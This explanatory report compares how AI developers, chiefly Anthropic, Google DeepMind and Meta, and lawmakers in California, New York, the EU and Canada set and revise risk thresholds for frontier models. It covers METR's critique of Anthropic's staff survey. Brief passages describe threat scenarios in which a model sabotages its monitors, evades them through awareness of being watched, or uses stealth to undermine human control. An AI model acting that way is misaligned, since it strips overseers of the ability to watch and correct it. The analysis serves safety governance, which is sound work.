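Version 3.4 requires only that automation plausibly caused much of the doubling, so a genuine dispute over the cause should count in favour of stricter duties. But Anthropic decides what is plausible, so the low standard of proof helps only if Anthropic is willing to remain in doubt. In April, it was confident that the cause was human research.

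Version 3.4 also excludes speed-ups that only offset a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI, and AI tools brought it back to normal, the threshold would not be met, even though AI had doubled the pace compared with what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic argues that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a fair reason not to call this runaway growth, but half of all progress would by then depend on AI, and the pace could jump if whatever was slowing it down went away.

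### A staff survey in place of saturated tests

The first branch, full substitution, requires evidence about what models can do, and Anthropic's tests were becoming less able to provide it. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored close to the maximum on most tasks in one set of research tests. A second set could rule out the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job only if the model scored below 0.6, and it scored 0.613. That month, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and more subjective.

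Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6, with up to three months of improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher. The company reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, and it rated the risk from automated research as "very low".

METR examined this reasoning in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field of research.

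METR's most serious objection was to the survey's answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 people could have thought there was a 40% chance and Anthropic would still have reported a unanimous no. When a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, even a 1% chance matters, but the lowest option covered both 1% and 49%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

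METR also doubted that staff could judge the question well, because its earlier experiment had found that software developers misjudge how much AI helps them. It considered 16 people a small sample; even if all of them had clearly answered no, up to about 17% of all staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. The wording may also have influenced respondents. Staff were told that the survey was a main input for ruling the danger in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.

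Five of the 16 at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with the people who gave reassuring answers. Rechecking only the worrying answers can correct false alarms, but it cannot reveal reassuring answers that were wrong. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

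METR had two further objections to the argument as a whole. It wanted Anthropic to give evidence for its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing everyone. If models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress might still accelerate dramatically. A survey about replacing staff therefore provides little evidence about the second branch of the threshold.

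Another significant objection in METR's original review was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. One of the five respondents never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and published a second version of its review on that assumption. Most of the objections remained, because correcting the text could not fix the survey itself.

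For its next survey, on Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 people, hardly more than before, and this time did not follow up on worrying answers. One said the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that a follow-up would have lowered these numbers, but published them as they were. It had received METR's draft objections two weeks earlier, but did not say that they had prompted the change in method.

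The review was not fully independent because Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. METR wants to limit that right to removing sensitive information. Anthropic removed nothing and allowed METR to say publicly that it was doing the review.

By August, Anthropic had a new risk report that, according to Webull, described AI as making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic rated the risk as "low" but said it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests were saturating.

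Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes CoBench, a harder test that Anthropic had also built. It measures how often a model finds the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have solved. Anthropic believes a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Three more gains of that size would take the score past 85%. The comparison is slightly unfair to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had left out the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. The scores therefore also understate how many of the original problems both models can solve.

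### From fixed levels to argued cases

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required, and it committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped fixed levels for future models. Instead, a developer whose model crosses a threshold should make a strong argument that the model will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic still uses the term ASL for its existing safeguards.

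Anthropic says it made the change because it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough, and because it found lists of required controls too rigid. The change began in October 2024, when version 2.0 replaced tests chosen in advance with a duty to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic said then that fixed tests might miss new dangers or flag models as dangerous too early. The Opus 4 results support this, since using the virology quiz as a fixed trigger would have required ASL-3 for every model that beat the experts.

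Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer pauses and the rest do not, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow those recommendations by itself.

This makes the duty to delay much narrower. In the first case, Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until it matches them. Each case adds an all-of trigger to the nested rule, with a condition about competitors that Anthropic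 admits it often won't be able to establish. Anthropic can still choose to pause at other times.

A similar rule requires Anthropic to obtain an outside review when a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version also omits information that a safety researcher would need to assess the overall risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, but according to Mowshowitz it did not do so for the August report.

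An argued case can include evidence that no fixed score captures, such as the research mistakes Anthropic found in its records of Mythos Preview's work. It also gives more power to whoever judges the argument, usually the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic. Anthropic concedes in its policy that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument, and suggests that outside bodies should eventually decide.

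### Rewording thresholds as models approach them

Anthropic has also changed several thresholds and duties in ways that make them harder to trigger or easier to meet.

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and operate independently leads to more testing instead of automatic safeguards | The level first chosen did not need ASL-3 |
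| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | The main threats at this level do not depend on insiders stealing weights |
| 3.3, May 2026 | The threshold for new kinds of weapon requires a model to substitute for scarce experts | This describes the danger better |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A steady pace of progress kept up by AI does not count | Progress might not accelerate |

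The four revisions in the table all reduced what the policy required. Anthropic made the change to ASL-3 security in the same month that it first used ASL-3. Other revisions added thresholds, including one for AI research in 2024 and one for state-run weapons programmes in 2025.

Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons applied to a model that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic acknowledged in April that Mythos Preview and many other models already met a very literal reading of this threshold, because they make such groups more productive in general. It argued that the threshold was meant for a much larger change, like having constant access to a world-leading expert. It also said it would probably revise the wording, and did so seven weeks later.

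Some evidence supported Anthropic's reading. More than a dozen experts rated Mythos Preview's help on a scale from 0 to 4, and the median was 2. None gave a 4, the score for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. A threshold that many ordinary models already meet would also produce constant false alarms and fail to distinguish the dangerous models.

Mowshowitz accepts that rules sometimes need loosening but thinks developers do it too readily. Companies were originally supposed to commit in advance to act if a certain thing happened. He now expects Anthropic and its competitors to change or ignore a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act anyway when a model seems dangerous without crossing it. He wants a much higher bar for changing a rule because a model is about to trigger it, even when keeping the rule seems foolish and costly. He also worries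 that the new wording on weapons covers only one route to danger, the replacement of scarce experts.

The criticism applies less clearly to automated research. Anthropic says this threshold has been hard to put into words, and version 3.1 mainly clarified that doubling referred to overall progress, not researchers' productivity. But the July revision ruled out counting AI's contribution when the overall pace stays steady, and a month later Anthropic reported that AI was already speeding up its research significantly. The interpretation that the revision ruled out may well have been the next one under which Anthropic's models would have met the threshold.

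Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy with a list of changes, which its board must approve in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Outsiders can therefore see when a threshold changes, but the company can still change it while assessing a model. If Anthropic applied each new wording only to models it had not yet begun to test, it could correct a badly written threshold and still keep its existing commitment.

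## Threat-scenario thresholds at Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta both base their frameworks on threat scenarios, which describe how a catastrophe could happen. Each company works out which abilities a model would need to make each scenario possible, and takes on stricter duties if a model could help with any one scenario.

### Scenarios as a fault tree

Engineers draw this kind of nested rule as a fault tree, a diagram with an accident at the top and its possible causes below. Here the accident is severe harm, and below it is an OR gate with one branch for each scenario, so any one scenario is enough to cause the harm. Each branch ends in an AND gate that joins all the abilities the scenario requires.

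Suppose a developer considers two scenarios. An attack on a company network requires finding a flaw, spreading through the network and avoiding detection. A biological attack requires planning the attack and troubleshooting laboratory work. Model X has all three hacking abilities and neither biological one. Model Y can find flaws, spread through a network and plan a biological attack, but can't avoid detection or troubleshoot laboratory work. Both models have three of the five abilities, but only X can complete a scenario.

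The developer has one test for each ability. As in the Heron example, each test flags 10% of models that lack the ability and misses 20% of those that have it, and the errors are independent.

| Rule for the five tests | Fires on X (dangerous) | Fires on Y (harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| Any-one trigger | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Three-of-five rule | 59% | 59% |
| All-of trigger | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Fault tree | 52% | 14% |

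Neither rules that only count alarms nor an equal-weight sum can distinguish the two models. The fault tree can, but it misses almost half of models like X because it requires all three hacking tests to raise an alarm. The developer could lower the alarm lines until each test missed only 6.7% of models with the ability. In the bell-curve model used earlier, the tree would then miss 17% of models like X but also fire on 42% of models like Y.

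Branches can share an ability. In Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, one feared outcome is that people can no longer monitor an AI system while it operates. The system could sabotage its monitors or adapt its behaviour to evade them, and Meta lists awareness of being monitored as an enabling ability for both. If a model has all three abilities and each test detects its ability 80% of the time, the tree is triggered 0.8 × (1 − 0.2²) = 77% of the time. Treating the branches as independent would give 87%, which is too high because neither branch can be triggered if the awareness test fails to detect that ability.

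### Critical and Tracked Capability Levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then defines each CCL as the minimum abilities a model needs to cause that harm. Version 3.1, from April 2026, has five CCLs. Three concern misuse through weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The other two concern AI research. A model reaches one by substantially accelerating AI progress, and the other by fully automating a research team's work at a similar cost.

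Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains why research has two levels, acceleration and automation. The two would probably appear together, but either could raise some of the risks by itself, which is a good reason to use an any-one trigger.

The all-of conditions are harder to see. Google DeepMind's published CCL for weapons applies to a model that gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help in certain reference scenarios to add expected harm on a severe scale, but it doesn't list the abilities involved. Meta gives examples of enabling abilities but withholds the full list while it works out how to balance transparency and security. Outsiders therefore can't check whether either company has included an ability that its scenario doesn't need, which would make the rule too hard to trigger.

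Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers weapons. The other covers a model with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. This second TCL requires both abilities, but it does not require proof that together they create this danger.

When a model reaches a TCL, the company must assess the risk that remains after safeguards. At a CCL, it must also write a safety case, which argues that the remaining risk is acceptable in a form that colleagues or outsiders can examine. TCLs therefore make the company less likely to miss lesser dangers, without imposing the heaviest duties. The outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls them an improvement but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement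 with limited external accountability. One such judgement is where to draw the line between "significant" and "severe", since the framework sets no number of deaths or amount of damage for either.

### A cyber alert across several Gemini models

A model could cross a CCL between two rounds of testing. Google DeepMind therefore sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL. If the CCL were 80 on some scale and the alert threshold 60, the warning would come in time as long as models gained less than 20 points between tests. The company can test more often or lower the alert threshold if progress speeds up.

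An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework based the alert threshold on a defined set of tests. The current version also lets the company use expert assessments and other information. When a model reaches the threshold, staff assess how close it is to the CCL and prepare a response plan. The plan usually includes safeguards, but if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the company may update the alert threshold instead. Updating the threshold is a sensible response to a false alarm, but it also lets the company end an alert it finds inconvenient.

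Google DeepMind reported such an alert for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older cybersecurity test, but in a newer test it solved none of the 13 challenges from start to finish. The company concluded that the model had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL, and kept its safeguards in place as a precaution. Thirteen failures are limited evidence that the model can't solve such challenges, because a model with a true success rate of 20% would still fail all 13 about 5% of the time if the challenges were independent.

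The alert led to more testing of the next version. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reported that cyber ability had increased and that the model was again above the alert threshold but below the CCL. The company also tested Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation for reasoning, and found that it did considerably worse once that computation was taken into account. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the same threshold earlier, so at least four models had now set off the alert. By then the alert no longer distinguished one model from the next, and the duties depended on the company's judgement about the CCL.

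Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the weapons CCL, but further analysis led it to conclude that the model had not. In September 2025, the company revised its framework to focus on additional real-world harm instead of mainly on ability. Under the new version, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold, although it beat Deep Think on one set of biology tests and did about as well on a virology test. The company still kept its weapons safeguards. Expected harm may well be the better measure, but an outsider can't treat the missing alert as evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was less able than Deep Think.

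Google DeepMind also uses an all-of trigger for retesting. Before releasing a later version of a model, it requires a full assessment only if the version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if the company believes this could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. To judge the second condition, staff must predict part of what the full assessment would find.

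### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

The thresholds in Meta's first framework, from February 2025, mainly depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. In the 2026 version, they mainly depend on whether it could "substantially contribute" to one. Meta defines a uniquely enabling model as an essential controlling factor in an outcome, and a substantially contributing one as a material factor. Its change log lists no change to the rule that any one scenario is enough to meet a threshold.

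A group might have a 2% chance of completing an attack without AI, 9% with a rival's public model and 10% with Meta's. Meta's model would be a material factor but hardly essential, because the rival's is almost as useful. Under the old wording, a model could also stop being unique when a competitor released a similar one, so the rule would miss a growing number of dangerous models as the industry advanced.

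The bell-curve model shows how much the choice of verb could matter. Suppose experts score a model's contribution to each of three scenarios, with independent errors. Harmless models average 0 on every scenario, while dangerous models average 2.12 on one and 0 on the other two. The developer uses an any-one trigger for both verbs, with invented alarm lines of 2 for "uniquely enable" and 1 for "substantially contribute".

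| Wording | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| "Uniquely enable" | 7% | 43% |
| "Substantially contribute" | 40% | 9% |

The comparison uses the same definition of danger throughout. Most of the extra alarms would be false if only a uniquely enabling model counted as dangerous, but many would be correct if danger were judged by the total chance of an attack, which is the more sensible view for catastrophic harm.

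Meta softened the consequences in the same revision. The measure for its Critical level changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the one for High from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". A less burdensome duty justifies a more sensitive trigger, but a correct trigger also achieves less if the safeguards turn out to be weak. The revision therefore looks stricter than it is if judged by the new verb alone.

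The old verb, "uniquely enable", also still appears in part of the Critical level. A model is Critical if continued development could substantially contribute to any scenario, or if deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned setting. Meta's tests may also bring in a form of uniqueness, because Meta describes uplift studies as comparing people who use the new model with a control group that has existing resources, including existing AI models. A dangerous model that only equalled its rivals would show no uplift in such a study. Google DeepMind measures misuse against a world without generative AI, so a rival's release cannot prevent a model from reaching a CCL. A rival's release can still weaken the resulting duty, because the company considers rival models when deciding whether its safeguards are adequate.

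Meta's framework has twelve scenarios across cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. If each scenario had an independent false-alarm rate of 2%, at least one would be wrongly triggered for 22% of harmless models. For two of its cyber outcomes, Meta limits the effect of such false alarms by testing in stages. It starts with simple hacking challenges and allows ten attempts at each. Meta rates a model Moderate or lower if its success rate is below 75% in every category. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and does not deploy it until harder tests are complete. To confirm the High rating, Meta looks for results such as one complete attack on a realistic corporate network without setting off standard defences.

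### When a missing ability makes a model safe

An AND gate supports a simple safety argument that if an attack needs every ability on the list and the model lacks one, the model cannot enable the attack. Google DeepMind uses this reasoning to accept any model that reaches no CCL or TCL, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to the harm. OpenAI's three-skill condition for cybersecurity works in a similar way. The argument holds only if nothing else can supply the missing ability.

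Users can often supply abilities that a model lacks. Meta gives four example abilities for scenarios in which people of low or moderate skill make known weapons, including explaining technical material to non-experts. For one scenario with a well-resourced, highly skilled group, it gives only specialist knowledge, presumably because the group already has the other abilities. Google DeepMind reports that outside testers found a similar difference with Gemini 3 Pro, which could save technically trained users time but gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes hindered them.

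In ordinary research, too, teams already combine a model's abilities with their own. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some components of AI research while people remain involved, but has not significantly accelerated the whole process.

Tools can also fill a gap. Both companies test models with scaffolds and other aids, but this helps only if outsiders don't later build better ones. Meta presumes that a model keeps its old rating after "non-material" changes, even if those changes add tools that increase its dangerous abilities. Larger changes require a new report, so it matters a great deal which changes Meta counts as material.

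A second model may be the hardest source to rule out. An attacker could divide a task so that one model finds the flaw and another writes code that evades detection. Each model would pass if evaluators tested it alone. Meta says it "may" explore such combinations, which is weaker than committing to test them.

An attacker who can get help elsewhere with avoiding detection can complete the network attack using Model Y, yet the fault tree still misses the model 86% of the time. A failed test should therefore not be enough to count a capability as absent. Where a miss could do great harm, even a small chance that attackers can make up for the missing capability justifies the safeguards.

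The argument is much stronger when the missing ingredient is physical, because a user can't get it from a second model. Meta has not set a nuclear threshold, reasoning that the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is getting the materials, which a model's expert knowledge does not provide. Google DeepMind nevertheless includes nuclear weapons in its CCL, which guards against the possibility that a model could help people get around that obstacle.

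Developers have a good reason not to escalate on every partial ability. Meta's examples of enabling abilities include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry and summarising scientific information for non-experts, both of which a useful study assistant has. Finding software flaws helps people repair them as well as exploit them, and the Frontier Model Forum says that developers must weigh the benefits to defenders because many cyber abilities are dual-use. An any-one trigger on individual abilities would cover nearly every capable model, as it did with X and Y.

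A developer can avoid both problems by removing from the AND gate any ability that attackers could readily get elsewhere. If avoiding detection is such an ability, the hacking branch needs only the tests for finding flaws and spreading through a network. The tree then fires on Y 67% of the time instead of 14%. It would fire only about 9% of the time on a model with just one of those two hacking abilities and no biological ones, so most ordinary models would still not face the stricter duty. The developer would have to review which abilities to remove whenever new tools or rival models came out.

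## AI laws: compute and revenue tests, EU designation and Canada's points score

AI companies write their own capability thresholds, but lawmakers decide which companies must have them. They have mostly based that decision on facts an outsider could in principle check, such as the amount of compute used to train a model and the developer's revenue.

### Two lines in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses an all-of trigger: its heaviest duties apply only to developers that meet both a compute test and a revenue test. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a general-purpose model is a "frontier model" if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps, often called FLOP). Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if it and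 its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Over the compute line only | Over both lines |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Yes |
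| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Civil penalties under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The act requires developers with little revenue to report incidents, but its civil penalties apply only to large developers.

The revenue test in this all-of trigger limits the heavy duties to companies that can afford them. Revenue is not evidence that a model is dangerous, so this trigger differs from one that requires several tests to indicate danger. The Legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but it acknowledged in the same findings that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

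The revenue test adds few misses as long as training is so expensive that mostly rich companies do it. Suppose the compute test catches 80% of dangerous models, and 90% of the models it catches come from developers with enough revenue. The two tests together then catch 72%. The most obvious exception is a start-up that trains a model with investors' money before it has many customers. The rule also applies with a delay, so a company whose revenue jumps from $100 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 does not become a large developer until January 2028.

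Lawmakers narrowed SB 53's trigger before passing the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and stopped covering foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the bill covered. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the Legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

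New York's RAISE Act originally combined the same compute threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Computing is a large part of training cost, so the cost condition would have excluded few models that met the compute threshold. Revenue is less closely tied to compute, and a revenue condition excludes a different group of developers.

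In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that brought New York's act into line with California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's bill text uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, but some duties are stricter. Frontier developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs, and they face penalties of up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

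In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law. The Illinois law also requires an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit and framework duties begin in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

### Anthropic's nested alternative

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, aimed mainly at the US federal government, would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026). This is a nested rule of the form "A, and either B or C".

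Four invented developers show how the rules differ. All their revenue comes from AI, and the compute figure is for their largest model.

| Developer | Training compute | Revenue | Research spending | California and New York | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 3 × 10²⁶ | $2 billion | $3 billion | Heavy duties | Covered |
| Birch | 3 × 10²⁶ | $50 million | $2 billion | Light duties | Covered |
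| Cedar | 5 × 10²⁵ | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | None | Covered |
| Elm | 8 × 10²⁴ | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | None | Not covered |

The research-spending branch brings in Birch, the well-funded start-up that has lighter obligations under the state laws. The lower compute threshold brings in Cedar. Neither rule covers Elm, however capable its model is, because every route requires the compute condition. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. It also wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

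Anthropic's proposal counts only revenue from AI, whereas the state laws count all revenue, including that of affiliates. A small AI laboratory owned by a supermarket chain could therefore face the heavy duties in California but fall outside Anthropic's proposal.

The rules also differ on what counts as a critical safety incident. In California and New York, any one of four events is enough, but some of them have a second condition. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. According to the Assembly committee, California's lawmakers deliberately limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. Anthropic would count the theft by itself, which would give the government a chance to respond before anyone is hurt. Such thefts are rare and serious enough that this should cause few false alarms.

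For blocking unsafe models, Anthropic describes an any-one trigger as one option. An agency could act if any of the following were true:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- An assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

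Only the last of these requires judging how dangerous a model is. The others are procedural failures, which are easier to prove in court.

### A fixed line while training gets cheaper

In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported that, by outside estimates, only a few models exceeded 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek's latest models did not, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar American models. Those results are evidence of weak safeguards more than of dangerous ability, but weak safeguards make a model's abilities easier to misuse.

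Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* approves of the law's limited scope but warns that a fixed compute threshold will miss efficient new models and still flag inefficient old ones. It gives a doubling time of about 16 months for algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 would need about half as many by January 2027. It would need 10²⁵ after 16 × log₂10 ≈ 53 months, in early 2030.

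California may lower its compute threshold much sooner. Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations in November 2026 that include baseline safety standards for all AI developers and a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January. On 7 December, lawmakers introduced AB 1, which would cut the threshold to 10²⁵ and embed evaluators in the companies, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026). More efficient training can explain only a small part of a tenfold cut after 15 months. The rest must reflect a judgement that the original threshold was too high or that the danger now justifies covering more models.

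### A presumption and a designation in the EU

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, mainly to document it, and heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". The heavier duties include adversarial testing, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, compares these two tiers with California's.

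Under Article 51, a model enters the heavier tier if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The second is that the European Commission decides the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Neither condition depends on revenue, so the law presumes systemic risk for Birch as well as for Ash and Cedar.

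A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks, but if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the heavier duties still apply. A provider that notifies before training ends may have to base its arguments on forecasts of what the model will be able to do. Above the threshold, this works like a rule-out standard, because doubt counts against the provider. Below it, the Commission must show that a model presents systemic risks.

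The Commission can use its power of decision on a model like Elm's. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters, or weights
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or substitutes such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks, its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
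- the number of registered end-users

The criteria have no fixed weights, and no total score triggers a designation. If Elm's model had 20,000 business users and excellent benchmark results but modest compute, one official might designate it and another might not. But the Commission can discount an uninformative measure, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Opus 4. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

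By the end of 2025, the Commission had announced no designation under Annex XIII and no successful rebuttal. Its power to fine providers of general-purpose models starts only in August 2026. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a provider's arguments can stay confidential. Outsiders might therefore detect a successful rebuttal only by noticing that a model with very high training compute is missing from the list.

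The Commission can also change the compute figure, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. In California, any change must go through the Legislature. This makes it harder for an agency to widen the law on its own, but also slower to correct an outdated threshold.

### Canada's points score

Canada's federal government uses a weighted score to set duties for AI. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make, or help officials make, administrative decisions about people, such as whether to grant a visa or a benefit. Before using one, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

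Each answer about risk earns points. On reversibility, for example, a decision scores 1 if its effects are easily reversed and 4 if they are irreversible. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels applies.

| Level | Share of risk points | Outside review | Who makes the final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system may | No special approval |
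| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Two experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | A person | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The duties to explain decisions and train staff also grow with the level.

The mitigation questions cover topics such as consultation, data quality and privacy. A department deducts 15% from its risk score if it earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, and nothing otherwise.

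Suppose a department builds a system to screen benefit claims, with simplified maximums of 200 risk points and 60 mitigation points. The system has 110 risk points, or 55%, which puts it at Level III. The department has 48 mitigation points, exactly 80%, so the risk score falls to 110 × 0.85 = 93.5, or 46.75% of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II. With 47 mitigation points, it would have stayed at Level III.

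One mitigation point therefore determines whether a person must make the final decision on each claim. The same deduction moves systems with a risk score between 51% and about 59% from Level III to Level II, and those between 76% and about 88% from Level IV to Level III. A system at 65% stays at Level III however good its mitigation is.

Rewarding mitigation is reasonable because a well-managed system is less dangerous, but the deduction is the same whether or not the measures address the system's main risk. Strong privacy protection could help a system avoid the requirement that humans make the decisions, even if its main risk were wrongful refusals. Increasing the deduction with each mitigation point would remove the jump at 80%, but measures that don't address the main risk would still count.

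The score also lacks an override. The directive describes Level IV decisions as often having irreversible and perpetual effects, yet answering "irreversible" adds only three points more than answering "easily reversible", or 1.5% of the maximum score in the example. A system with irreversible effects could be rated Level II if its data, technology and purpose scored low. Having the "irreversible" answer set a minimum level would fix this without changing the rest of the questionnaire.

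There is little evidence of how well the score works. In 2024, a group led by Joanna Redden at Western University published the Tracking Automated Government register, which lists 303 automated tools used by public bodies across Canada. By then, federal departments had published fewer than two dozen assessments. The directive excludes provincial bodies, older systems and tools that play no part in administrative decisions, so the gap does not show how many departments broke the rules. With so few published scores and no independent record of which systems later caused harm, nobody can estimate how often the questionnaire assigns the wrong level.

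### Compute lines or a composite index

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. For example, Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters that was less than a year older. Better data, training on a larger model's outputs, access to tools and extra compute when the model is used can all make a model more capable without adding much to its training compute. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

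In the same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute cutoffs in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but developers can calculate it easily before training starts, and outsiders can check it against records of chips and cloud use. They therefore want regulators to use compute as a first filter to select models for closer study, and to choose safeguards based on that study.

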